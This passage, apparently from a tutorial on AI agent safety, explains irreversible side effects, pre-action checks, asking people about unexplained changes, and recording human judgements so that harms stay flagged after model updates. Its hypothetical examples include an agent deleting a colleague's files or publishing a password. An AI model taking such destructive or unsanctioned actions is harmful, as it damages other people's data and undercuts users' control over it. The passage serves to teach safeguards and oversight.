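An agent can't undo some effects of its actions. It can recover a deleted file from a snapshot, but it can't make someone forget a message they have read. If it published a password, other people may already have it. A correction or refund may reduce the harm, but it is a new action with effects of its own.

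For such actions, the check has to happen before the agent acts. The system in *Planarian* blocks any change to an outside service that it has no way to reverse. The prototype can reverse only database commands, so an agent couldn't send email through the system at all. Chen's safe default is less restrictive, because the agent can still write a draft for a person to send. SpecAgent holds refunds and similar changes for review, but in the retail tests its standard version didn't hold replies to customers, who may act on a wrong reply immediately.

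### Asking a person

The agent may know exactly what it changed but not whether anyone minds. A person can judge that, but people have limited time. The detector in the earlier example raised 109 alarms for nine real side effects, and at two minutes per alarm, a person would need more than three and a half hours to check them all. So it makes sense for the agent to investigate first and ask only about changes it can't explain or whose importance it can't judge.

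Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback can be biased or late, and that people and agents may describe the same situation differently. Most users would find a list of 3,000 file paths hard to assess, but they could more easily answer a question such as "The cleanup also removed 4 GB from a colleague's folder. Should I restore it?"

An agent can also ask a person before it acts. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes only what it is sure it may change, and asks only if it finds none. This reduces the number of questions, but the agent can't ask about anything its model doesn't represent.

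### Updating the model without losing the warning

After an unexpected effect, the agent should correct its forward model so that it can predict the effect next time. But the comparison will then no longer flag that effect, because a predicted effect produces no error.

The agent therefore has to store a person's judgement that the effect is unwanted, separately from the fact that it occurs:

| Model updated? | Recorded as unwanted? | What happens the next time |
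|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent repeats the damage, and the alarm goes off again |
| Yes | No | The agent repeats the damage, and there is no alarm |
| No | Yes | The agent repeats the damage, but can recognise it immediately |
| Yes | Yes | The agent can foresee the damage and choose another action |

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a way to use such judgements. The agent learns a penalty from people's feedback, then minimizes it while staying within a set margin of its best possible performance on the task. Suppose the fastest cleanup takes 10 minutes and deletes the colleague's files, while a careful one takes 12 minutes and spares them. If the agent may take up to 20% longer than the fastest method, it can choose the careful cleanup, but if the limit is 10%, it will delete the files again. Because this method puts the task first, they consider it unsuitable for safety-critical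 side effects. If deleting the files were safety-critical, a rule forbidding it outright would be safer.

People may also decide that a side effect is acceptable, such as users having to log in again. If the agent records this decision, it won't have to ask again, but it also needs to record the conditions, because permission to log everyone out at night doesn't cover doing so in the middle of the working day.
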